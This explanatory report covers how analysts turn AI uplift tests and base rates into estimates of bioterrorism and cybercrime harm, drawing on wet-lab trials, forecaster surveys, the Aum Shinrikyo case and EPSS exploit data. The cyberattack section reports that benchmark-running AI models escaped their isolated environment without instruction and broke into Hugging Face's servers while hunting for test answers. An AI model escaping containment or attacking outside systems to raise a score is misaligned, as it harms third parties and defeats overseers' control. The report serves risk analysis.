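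The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a task closer to laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an overview from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that nonexperts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. CSIS notes that participants only had to write the procedure. Treating the result as a measure of danger means assuming that a beginner could also carry it out.

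### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit, tested that assumption in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. After everyone took a four-hour course in using AI, Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that developers normally use.

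The study ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The instructions gave only the goals, so participants had to find a procedure and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

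Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

Nine people finished, which is too few to measure a difference between the groups. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

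The earlier stages are more informative because more people reached them. The researchers divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 22 comparisons are not independent, because the steps come in sequences and someone who starts well also counts as a success at later steps. In cell culture, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of people without it (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis added after the fact, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

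AI models gave usable instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from text. During the trial, the AI users came to think AI was helping them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

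### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would finish the core tasks. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Share finishing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
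|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial could not measure the difference between the groups precisely, but it clearly refutes the forecast of 27%. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 AI users would be expected to finish, and it would be extremely unlikely for only four to do so. Active Site had made a similar mistake when it planned the trial around rates of 19% and 40%.

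The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate judgments, though 17 people is a small sample. Perhaps experts forget how hard the basics once were. Expert red-teaming depends on similar judgments about what a beginner could do with good advice, so its conclusions should be treated with caution too.

After learning the result, the forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. Parry and colleagues also asked them how the AI group would do if the trial were repeated. The median forecast was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models.

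### Why the results differ

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico looked more favorable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, a gap at least this large in AI's favor would occur by chance about one time in four even if AI made no difference. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not present the result as proof of uplift, and they argue that such studies should focus on observing how people use the models. In early trial runs, another version of ChatGPT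 repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have.

| Study | People | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology questions and coding | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Three-day experiment with expert help | 1 of 5 finished | 3 of 5 finished |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core tasks in eight weeks, alone | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |

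All three results can be true. A model can supply the whole answer to a desk-based task for the novice to copy, but in a laboratory the novice has to do the work, and a long procedure fails if any stage fails. As an invented example, suppose the three core stages have success rates of 60%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to an overall rate of 6%. If AI raises the first rate to 75% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises only to 7.5%, or about one extra finisher among 77 people.

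By the same arithmetic, a better model could have a sudden effect. If it also raised the weakest stage from 20% to 60%, the total would jump to 22.5%. In the Active Site trial, DNA assembly was one of the hardest stages, and the AI models often got it wrong. Hong and colleagues note that specialized biology tools released since make far fewer errors when analyzing DNA sequences.

### Stronger models and more skilled users

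The models in these trials are now well over a year old. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to a METR essay by Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark. He thinks finding people who can run such a trial is harder than finding the money.

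Developers have reached more worrying conclusions about newer models. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 and judged that, without its safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic was also much less sure that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 than it had been about earlier models. The Active Site result is a weak reason to doubt that the model could help well-resourced attackers, because the novices failed at lab work partly for lack of practical skill, and a well-resourced group can hire people who have it. Trained people are also more likely to notice when a model is wrong. Righetti wants trials with teams of experts, but expects them to be substantially harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

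Novices might also do better with more practice in using AI. In the Active Site trial, four in ten of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to the model, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have brought useful advice. But the people who used AI most did no better at cell culture.

Other features of the trial made the work easier or harder than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants could attempt virus production with ready-made DNA even if they had failed to assemble their own. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and make each stage work before starting the next. But participants could not ask anyone for help, even on an online forum, and they had to stop after eight weeks, while an attacker could keep trying for a year.

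### Whom the volunteers stand for

Before applying a trial's success rate to attackers, an analyst needs to decide which attackers to consider. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project by a different Zhang, compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers. For cyberattacks, Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no particular attacker.

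The project recommends that test designers specify six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The Active Site volunteers were an unusual mixture by this standard. They were beginners working alone, but they had free use of a fully equipped laboratory, which in the real world is usually available only to people with training.

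The six attributes do not include willingness to attack, and the trial did not measure it. Students who answer an advertisement for paid laboratory work may be more diligent than the average would-be attacker or less determined than a fanatic.

### Attacks on computer systems

Cyberattack tests can be more realistic because they can use the same software as the real target. ExploitGym, a benchmark published in May 2026, contains 898 tasks in which the model has to turn a real flaw in popular software into a working attack. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the two best models in the original study solved 157 and 120 of the tasks.

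In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards against harmful use.

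A reader who draws conclusions about real attacks from a benchmark has to assume that the model would succeed against a live target. A company has alarms and security staff to detect intruders and shut them out, which a test system may lack.

An accident in July 2026 showed what models could do against such a company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, chiefly an unreleased research model, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, without any person telling them to, they escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

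Before the accident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. The models exchanged messages during the break-in, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They kept trying when a task seemed impossible, and some then looked for solutions on other companies' systems, but the break-in did not improve their scores.

Outsiders can check much of this story because the victim, Hugging Face, published its own account first. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew who was responsible. It reported that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, but reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. OpenAI traced the activity to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

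The incident shows that AI models can break into a real, defended company without a person directing them. It was not misuse, because nobody used the models to cause harm. Singer's formula would have put the threat at zero because no person intended an attack, so it does not cover harm that a model does on its own.

A criminal who wanted to repeat the break-in would need a model of similar ability with its safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

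For five days the break-in looked like a malicious attack. Hugging Face reported it to the police and wondered whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or bypassed a commercial model's safeguards. Anyone counting malicious AI attacks that week would have included it, because Hugging Face's logs recorded what the intruder did but not whether a person intended harm.

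## How often people use the harmful capabilities they have

Laboratory tests help show how many people could use a model to cause a given harm. An assessment also needs the share of those people who try in a year. Analysts usually start estimating that share from a base rate, which is how often an event happened in a comparable set of past cases, called the reference class.

To estimate a base rate, an analyst chooses a reference class, counts the events in it, and divides by the exposure, meaning the number of people or years in which an event could have happened. If a city with 200 banks had 40 bank robberies in ten years, the exposure is 2,000 bank-years and the rate is 2% per bank per year. The analyst then states the uncertainty. Because counts vary by chance, 40 robberies are compatible with a true rate of about 1.4% to 2.7%. That range accounts only for chance, not for unreported robberies,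 and it cannot be used to estimate the risk at a bank that has just dismissed its guards.

### Biological terrorism

Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) searched a University of Maryland database for uses of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by groups and individuals outside any government from 1990 through 2020. They found 123 events involving biological agents, or about four a year. If the events were independent, allowing for chance would put the true rate between roughly 3.3 and 4.7 a year. They probably are not independent, since one group can be behind several events and news coverage can inspire imitators.

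The database includes only intentional events that involve violence, planned violence or a threat of violence. A plan or a threat counts as one event, just as a release does, so most people would not call all of these events attacks. The database excludes purely criminal acts with no ideological motive, such as poisoning a spouse for insurance money. Ricin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person, was the most common agent, used or named in 51 of the 123 events. Together, the events killed 19 people and injured 59.

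Other counts are much lower. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports that an earlier paper by Tin and two co-authors found 33 biological attacks from 1970 through 2019. For the same years, *Going Viral*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports 38 in the Global Terrorism Database, out of more than 200,000 terrorist events of all kinds. Both figures average less than one attack a year. Righetti (2025) points out in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that the database may omit plots that police foiled or plotters abandoned.

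The higher count, which includes plots and threats, is relevant to how many people want to use biological weapons, but only releases are relevant to how many people those weapons will hurt. The choice of years also matters. A count that starts in 1990 leaves out the 1984 Rajneeshee attack, in which the cult made about 750 people in Oregon ill to try to keep them from voting in a local election. That attack injured over ten times as many people as all 123 later events combined.

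Every count also misses events that never became public. Righetti finds about eight publicly known ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year set out to use ricin there. If they are right, the public record is too low by a factor of more than 30, an error far larger than the chance variation in any of these counts.

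AI developers worry most about a deliberate epidemic, an attack with no recorded cases. The rate of such attacks could still be above zero, but the absence of cases limits how high it can plausibly be.

### Aum Shinrikyo

A low count of harmful acts can mean that few people want to commit them or that few are able to. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a huge scale and had far more money than most terrorists. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek tells the cult's story using interviews that former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and his colleagues held with members, some of them on death row.

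By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, about $60 million in today's money according to an estimate that Righetti cites. The head of its biological program had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. In 1990 and 1993 the cult released large amounts of what it hoped were deadly biological agents, including around the Japanese parliament. No one is known to have fallen ill, including the members who accidentally exposed themselves.

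The cult then used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, to kill about 20 people in two attacks, the second on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig attributes the difference to the kind of skill involved. He argues that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Novices in the Active Site trial lacked the same kind of skill.

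Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the cult's failure as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is very difficult. Bleek mostly agrees, because he thinks the cult probably never had a harmful agent to release and that several other obstacles would have stopped it if it had. But he blames the cult's incompetence as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be more competent. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that the Americans were exaggerating the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

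Bleek knows of only one other non-state attempt to make and spread agents of this kind, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI's suspect was a government anthrax researcher, so the sender probably had the right expertise. A rich organization without it had harmed nobody. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that expertise may have mattered more than money, and an AI model might supply that expertise.

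The count also depends heavily on the unit, as Aum shows. Aum appears once for each release in a list of events, but only once in a list of groups that have tried to kill on a large scale. Its releases could easily have been left out of both lists. Neighbors complained to the police about the smell of one release in 1993, and the police took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack two years later.

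### The Lugar survey

Where the record is thin, governments often ask experts instead. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, the chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, gives their median estimates:

| Attack, anywhere in the world | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
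|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 10% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 15% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") attack affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 40% |

Lugar wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten, although he had not asked anyone for a combined figure. He warned that no formula could combine the four medians, because the risks are not independent. But his numbers are close to the 48% and 67% that result from treating the risks as independent.

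No nuclear, biological or radiological attack of the kind the survey described took place in the following twenty years. The chemical forecast is harder to score. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, but the explosives seem to have caused most of the deaths. In December 2009, near the end of the five-year forecast period, one of the 85 respondents reprinted the forecasts on the blog Arms Control Wonk in a post wryly titled *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) lists the survey among the most notorious predictions of its kind and puts "informed" in quotation marks when describing the respondents.

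Some of this scorn is deserved, but less than it seems. If the chance of an attack really was 50%, five quiet years would still happen half the time. Those years favor a skeptic who had said 5% by a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 to 0.5, or about 2 to 1, which is weak evidence. Twenty quiet years are stronger evidence. If the risk had stayed at 50% in every five-year period, the chance of four quiet periods in a row would be about 6%, so 50% was very probably too high as a standing rate.

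The biological forecast alone is more consistent with the record. If the chance of a major attack is 10% every five years, the chance of twenty years without one is about 66%, so the median respondent should have expected none in that time. The record does refute the most extreme answers. Four respondents were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years, and four put the chance of a major biological attack at 97% or more.

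Defenders of the survey can also argue that warnings led governments to act. Almost four-fifths of respondents thought their countries were spending too little on preventing proliferation, and a program Lugar had co-founded was already destroying Soviet weapons. But someone who credits every quiet year to prevention lets no evidence count against the forecast, as the analysts did over Iraq.

The survey's worst fault was how widely its respondents disagreed. Three put the ten-year risk of a major chemical attack at zero and three put it at 100%. When experts disagree that much, their median is a poor substitute for a measurement, but people use it as one. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) reviewed how later writers treated the survey. One of them noted that most respondents put the risk of a nuclear attack within ten years between 10% and 50%, and that the high end would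 justify five times as much defensive spending as the low end.

### Software flaws

Software provides the best measurements of how often a known way to do harm leads to real attacks. When someone publishes a flaw that could let an attacker into a program, it normally gets a numbered entry in a public catalog, so researchers can count the published flaws. Security companies' sensors on many networks record attempts to exploit each one. This gives researchers thousands of events to study, rather than a few dozen in half a century.

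Cyentia Institute's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* summarizes the paper that introduced EPSS, a model that predicts which software flaws attackers will exploit. The paper's data covered 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018, and attackers exploited 921 of them within a year of publication. Cyentia's 2024 study, *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, covered exploitation at any time after publication. The newest figure comes from Empirical Security (2026), the company that now develops EPSS.

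| Source | What it measured | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Original EPSS paper | Exploited within 12 months of publication | 3.7% |
| Cyentia Institute, 2024 | Ever seen exploited | About 6% |
| Empirical Security, 2026 | Ever exploited | About 2.5% |

The two "ever" figures differ by a factor of more than two, perhaps because the companies use different sensors and standards of evidence, or because many of the newest flaws have not had time to attract attackers. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* reports that the 6% represents 13,807 exploited flaws and that the share had been holding steady. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a stricter list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which requires reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedy, and which had only about 1,100 entries in mid-2024. Still, by all these counts, attackers leave the great majority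 of published flaws alone.

Attackers are much more likely to use some flaws than others. The EPSS paper examined 16 features of each flaw, including who made the software and whether anyone had published code for exploiting it. Flaws with ready-to-use attack code had the highest exploitation rate of any group. Such code proves that the attack works and gives others the means to carry it out. It may not cause all of the difference, because people prefer to write code for flaws that are worth attacking anyway, but it is useful for prediction either way. About half of the flaws that a later version of EPSS scored at 10% or higher were exploited, and this group included 80% of all exploited flaws. An analyst who knows that a flaw scored in this range should therefore start from an estimate much closer to 50% than to 6%.

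Timing varies just as widely. In the 2024 study, half of the flaws that attackers ever used were first attacked within 139 days of publication. But 38% of current attack attempts targeted flaws more than ten years old, so a capability that nobody has misused after a year may still be misused later. Attackers exploit other flaws, called zero-days, before the software's maker has issued a fix. Google knows of 100 zero-days exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). These counts include only detected cases, so the true numbers are higher.

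Applying the 6% to biology or any other harm would be a mistake, because the figure is a share of flaws, not of people. Thousands of criminals and spies, many of whom do this for a living, search the same catalog for flaws they can use, and one good flaw may serve them for years. If they all ignore a flaw, little can be inferred about their intent, because they may be using a better one. Bioterrorism has no comparable profession and offers very little profit.

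### When an old rate stops applying

A base rate is a good forecast only while the conditions that kept events rare persist. For zero-days, those conditions may be changing. Finding an unknown flaw used to take rare expertise, and Google's annual count stayed between 60 and 100 for several years. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day attack code that the company believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, and Google may have stopped them by alerting the software's maker. One case does not establish a trend, but the 2025 count of 90 zero-days is now a doubtful basis for forecasting 2027.

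As far as the Active Site trial could show, the barrier in biology that stopped Aum still held for beginners using the AI models of mid-2025. It is unknown whether the barrier still holds for people using the models of late 2026.

Predicting future events from a past yearly rate assumes that the number of potential attackers or targets stays the same. Suppose AI tools help researchers publish 100,000 flaws in a year instead of 40,000, and the share attackers exploit falls from 6% to 3%. The number of exploited flaws would still rise from 2,400 to 3,000.

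Restraint is hardest to assess when people held back because a project was difficult. Many people who would never start a project that needed years of training might start one that needed a few weeks, and a count of past attempts leaves them out. Other reasons for restraint would remain even if the method became easier. *Going Viral* argues that a contagious weapon makes no sense for most terrorist groups because it would kill their own supporters, and that the COVID-19 pandemic made this plainer. The exceptions are groups that want to destroy nearly everyone, such as apocalyptic cults. So a model that made such weapons easy to produce might hardly change the behavior of a nationalist militia but could make a large difference to a cult like Aum Shinrikyo.

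### Two defensible answers

One way to avoid the problem of difficulty is to look at violence that has always been easy to commit. Righetti uses this method alongside a more conventional one to estimate how often people with a science degree would try to start an epidemic.

His conventional reference class is past attempts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He looks for people who might plausibly have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, and settles on about two cases in 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million people per year. (A person-year is one person observed for one year.) His other reference class is plots by Americans to assassinate the president. He counts about 32 in 400 million person-years, or nearly 0.1 per million people per year, and assumes that attempts to cause an epidemic might be about as frequent.

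Among 10 million capable people, the lower rate means one attempt every ten years, and the higher rate means one a year. Both classes are defensible. The weapons cases are closer to the event in question, but they include only people who tried despite the difficulty, and they omit plots that stayed secret. The assassination record is better evidence of how often people act on an extreme wish, because almost anyone can attempt an assassination and the attempts are hard to hide. But wanting to kill one famous person is quite different from wanting to kill millions of strangers.

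The denominator is also debatable. The whole US population has lived about 20 billion person-years since the Second World War, so Righetti's 400 million must cover a much smaller group, perhaps Americans with science degrees. But not all the plotters had science degrees. Dividing the same 32 plots by the whole population's person-years gives about 0.002 plots per million person-years, or one attempt every 50 years among the same 10 million people.

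The disagreement is about which past events resemble the future one, so more data on assassinations would not settle it. Averaging the three rates would only hide the disagreement. An analyst can instead do the rest of the calculation with each rate and see whether the results lead to different decisions.

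## Turning a test result into an estimate of harm

Suppose a trial finds that a new AI model enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a dangerous virus in a laboratory. To say how many more people are likely to die as a result, an analyst has to combine that finding with estimates of how many people would try, how many would avoid being caught, and what would happen next. Righetti does this in detail for one kind of attack in a 2025 report for GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy.

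In that attack, one to five people make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model leaves out governments, larger groups, and agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax. It also assumes that the AI has no safeguards against misuse, because the model is meant to help people decide how much safeguards are worth.

### Six parameters

expected deaths per year = people × share able to do the laboratory work × share who get past other obstacles × share who try in a year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

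Righetti divides the people who could afford a small laboratory into three groups: about 150,000 with doctorates in hands-on biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. These figures are among the better-supported inputs because governments publish statistics on degrees and wealth.

The second parameter is the chance that someone who sets out to make a known virus succeeds, given a working laboratory and no interference. It depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that of every 100 people who put in a month of effort, about 32 would continue for three months and 8 for a year. The experts and forecasters he surveyed gave a bachelor's graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after twelve. On those figures, 63% of successes come from the few who last at least a year. Because most novices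 give up early, an AI model would have to speed them up a great deal to make a large difference.

Someone who can make a virus in a well-run laboratory may still attract police attention, bungle the release, or fail to get the materials. The third parameter is the share of such people who would get past these obstacles. The fourth is the share of capable people who try in a given year, where trying means putting in at least a month of work.

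Righetti puts the fifth parameter, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, at about 20%, relying heavily on private conversations with experts. His rough breakdown is a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses the right one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads, which multiply to 16%. People in his survey tended to think that a suitable design either very probably exists or very probably doesn't, so few of them held a middling view like 40%.

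Righetti estimates deaths from the history of natural epidemics and arrives at an average of 2.5 million. A few very large epidemics account for much of that. Most of the averages he compares fall between 1 million and 4.5 million, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### Working through the numbers

The AI scenario starts from two hypothetical test results. In a three-month randomized trial, AI raises the share of bachelor's graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11%. In another trial, it helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for earlier teams that had only the internet. Unlike in the first result, slightly fewer people in the Active Site trial of mid-2025 models finished the core tasks with AI than without it.

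Righetti then assumes that AI doubles the laboratory success rate of biology PhDs and multiplies that of the third group by ten. He also assumes that the attempt rate doubles in the two larger groups, because people who know they have a better chance may be more willing to try. He leaves the third parameter unchanged. AI would help with planning, but the newly capable people would be less talented than the few who could have succeeded without it, and he assumes that these effects cancel out.

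| Before → after AI help | Biology PhDs | Bachelor's graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Get past other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Capable people | 20,100 → 40,200 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
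| Attempts per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

Adding the bottom row gives 0.0087 attempts a year (one every 115 years) before AI help and 0.0688 (one every 15 years) after it. If 20% of attempts cause an epidemic, AI help raises the annual risk from 0.17% to 1.4%.

Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", which is probably a mistake. His detailed table gives nearly the same figures as success rates, and he writes that biology PhDs should do better than others at this stage. Taken literally, the label would make the risk after AI help 2.4%.

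Most of the increase comes from the larger number of capable people. If the attempt rates had stayed the same, the risk would have risen to 0.8%. Doubling them in the two larger groups raises it further to 1.4%. The likely attacker changes too. Before AI help, biology PhDs make 70% of the attempts in the table, although they are less than 0.1% of the people in it. With AI help, they make 18%, and bachelor's graduates make 63%.

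Righetti's published risks, 0.15% and 1.05%, are a little lower than these. Part of the difference is rounding. His detailed tables have 26% where the summary has 33%, and 0.05% where it has 0.1% for the third group's laboratory success before AI help. Using those figures gives 0.15% and 1.1%. The rest may come from his Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each input at random from its plausible range, multiplies the draws, and repeats this 100,000 times. The middle result need not equal the product of the central inputs.

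### How wide the ranges are

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows medians, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| | Before AI help | After AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
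| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. That agreement also hides disagreement among the reviewers. On several parameters, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

The medians may understate the expected harm, which depends on the average. When a range has a long upper tail, the average is higher than the median. If the simulated risks roughly follow a lognormal curve, as most of the inputs do, the average risk after AI help is about two and a half times the median. Similarly, a 1.05% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average gives about 26,000 expected deaths a year. The published figure is 14,000, probably because it is the median of the simulation.

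### The estimate of intent

The attempt rate has the weakest support of the inputs. Righetti considered past attempts to get unconventional weapons, plots to assassinate the president, and several other kinds of violence. For example, he counts six commercial pilots since 1970 who deliberately crashed their planes, or about one per 3 million pilots per year. He thinks trying to start an epidemic is at least ten times rarer, which implies an annual rate below about 0.03 per million.

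He also multiplied the number of people with relevant extremist beliefs by the share of extremists who act on their beliefs. He treats the result, between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million, as a lower bound because not every attacker has an ideology. The survey gave much higher rates, some of which he considered absurd. He chose 0.03 per million for bachelor's graduates, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. He set the rate for biology PhDs ten times higher because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed.

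Righetti's assassination rate of nearly 0.1 per million appears to be an error. In his appendix, he divides the 32 known plots among about 175 million American adults over the decades since the Second World War, which gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. He seems to have counted the 32 plots twice in the main text. With this correction, the assassination plots and the weapons cases both suggest a rate below 0.03 per million. A rate of 0.03 could still be right, since both records omit secret plots and the superforecasters who reviewed his draft preferred a rate about three times higher.

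If every attempt rate is three times too high, the risk estimates with and without AI are both three times too high, but AI still multiplies the risk by about eight. An error in only one group's rate changes that multiple. If the rate for biology PhDs is 3 per million, the top of Righetti's range, AI raises the risk from 1.3% to 3.5%. This is less than a threefold increase because skilled people were already dangerous without AI. If the rate is 0.03 per million, the bottom of the range, AI raises the risk from 0.06% to 1.2%, an eighteenfold increase.

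### Why fivefold uplift might only double the risk

Parry and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without it. Under that assumption, the median forecast of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the forecast risk.

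The forecasters were predicting a different event from Righetti's. They counted any outbreak caused by people, even by accident, that kills at least 100,000 or does at least $1 trillion in damage. That could be a leak from a professional laboratory or an attack by a government, neither of which depends on what novices can do.

Suppose novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% risk. If they became five times as successful and the rest of the risk stayed the same, the total would be 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.7%. If they became ten times as successful, it would be 1.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked about a trial in which half of the participants finished, the median forecast was 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with it.

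Righetti's model works similarly. Before AI help, people without biology doctorates make 30% of the attempts in the table, so a fivefold increase in their laboratory success alone would multiply the risk by 2.2. Risk increases more in his scenario because it assumes that novices become ten or eleven times as successful, that PhDs also benefit, and that there are more attempts. Risk could grow faster than uplift if novices also became more likely to try. If they became five times as successful and three times as likely to try, their part of the forecasters' 0.3% would grow fifteenfold and the total would reach 1.7%.

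### Models of cybercrime

Analysts can check a model of cybercrime against more evidence, because attacks happen every day. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the method. The modelers choose the scenarios, build the models, and estimate these four factors for attackers who get little or no help from AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

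One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Without AI, the estimate is:

10 groups × 200 attempts per year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million per year

To get the ten groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assume that 200 of these are organized groups of about ten people, then keep only those that attack companies of the right size in the way the model covers. Although they use published figures for several of these steps, their estimate still ranges from 1 to 40 groups.

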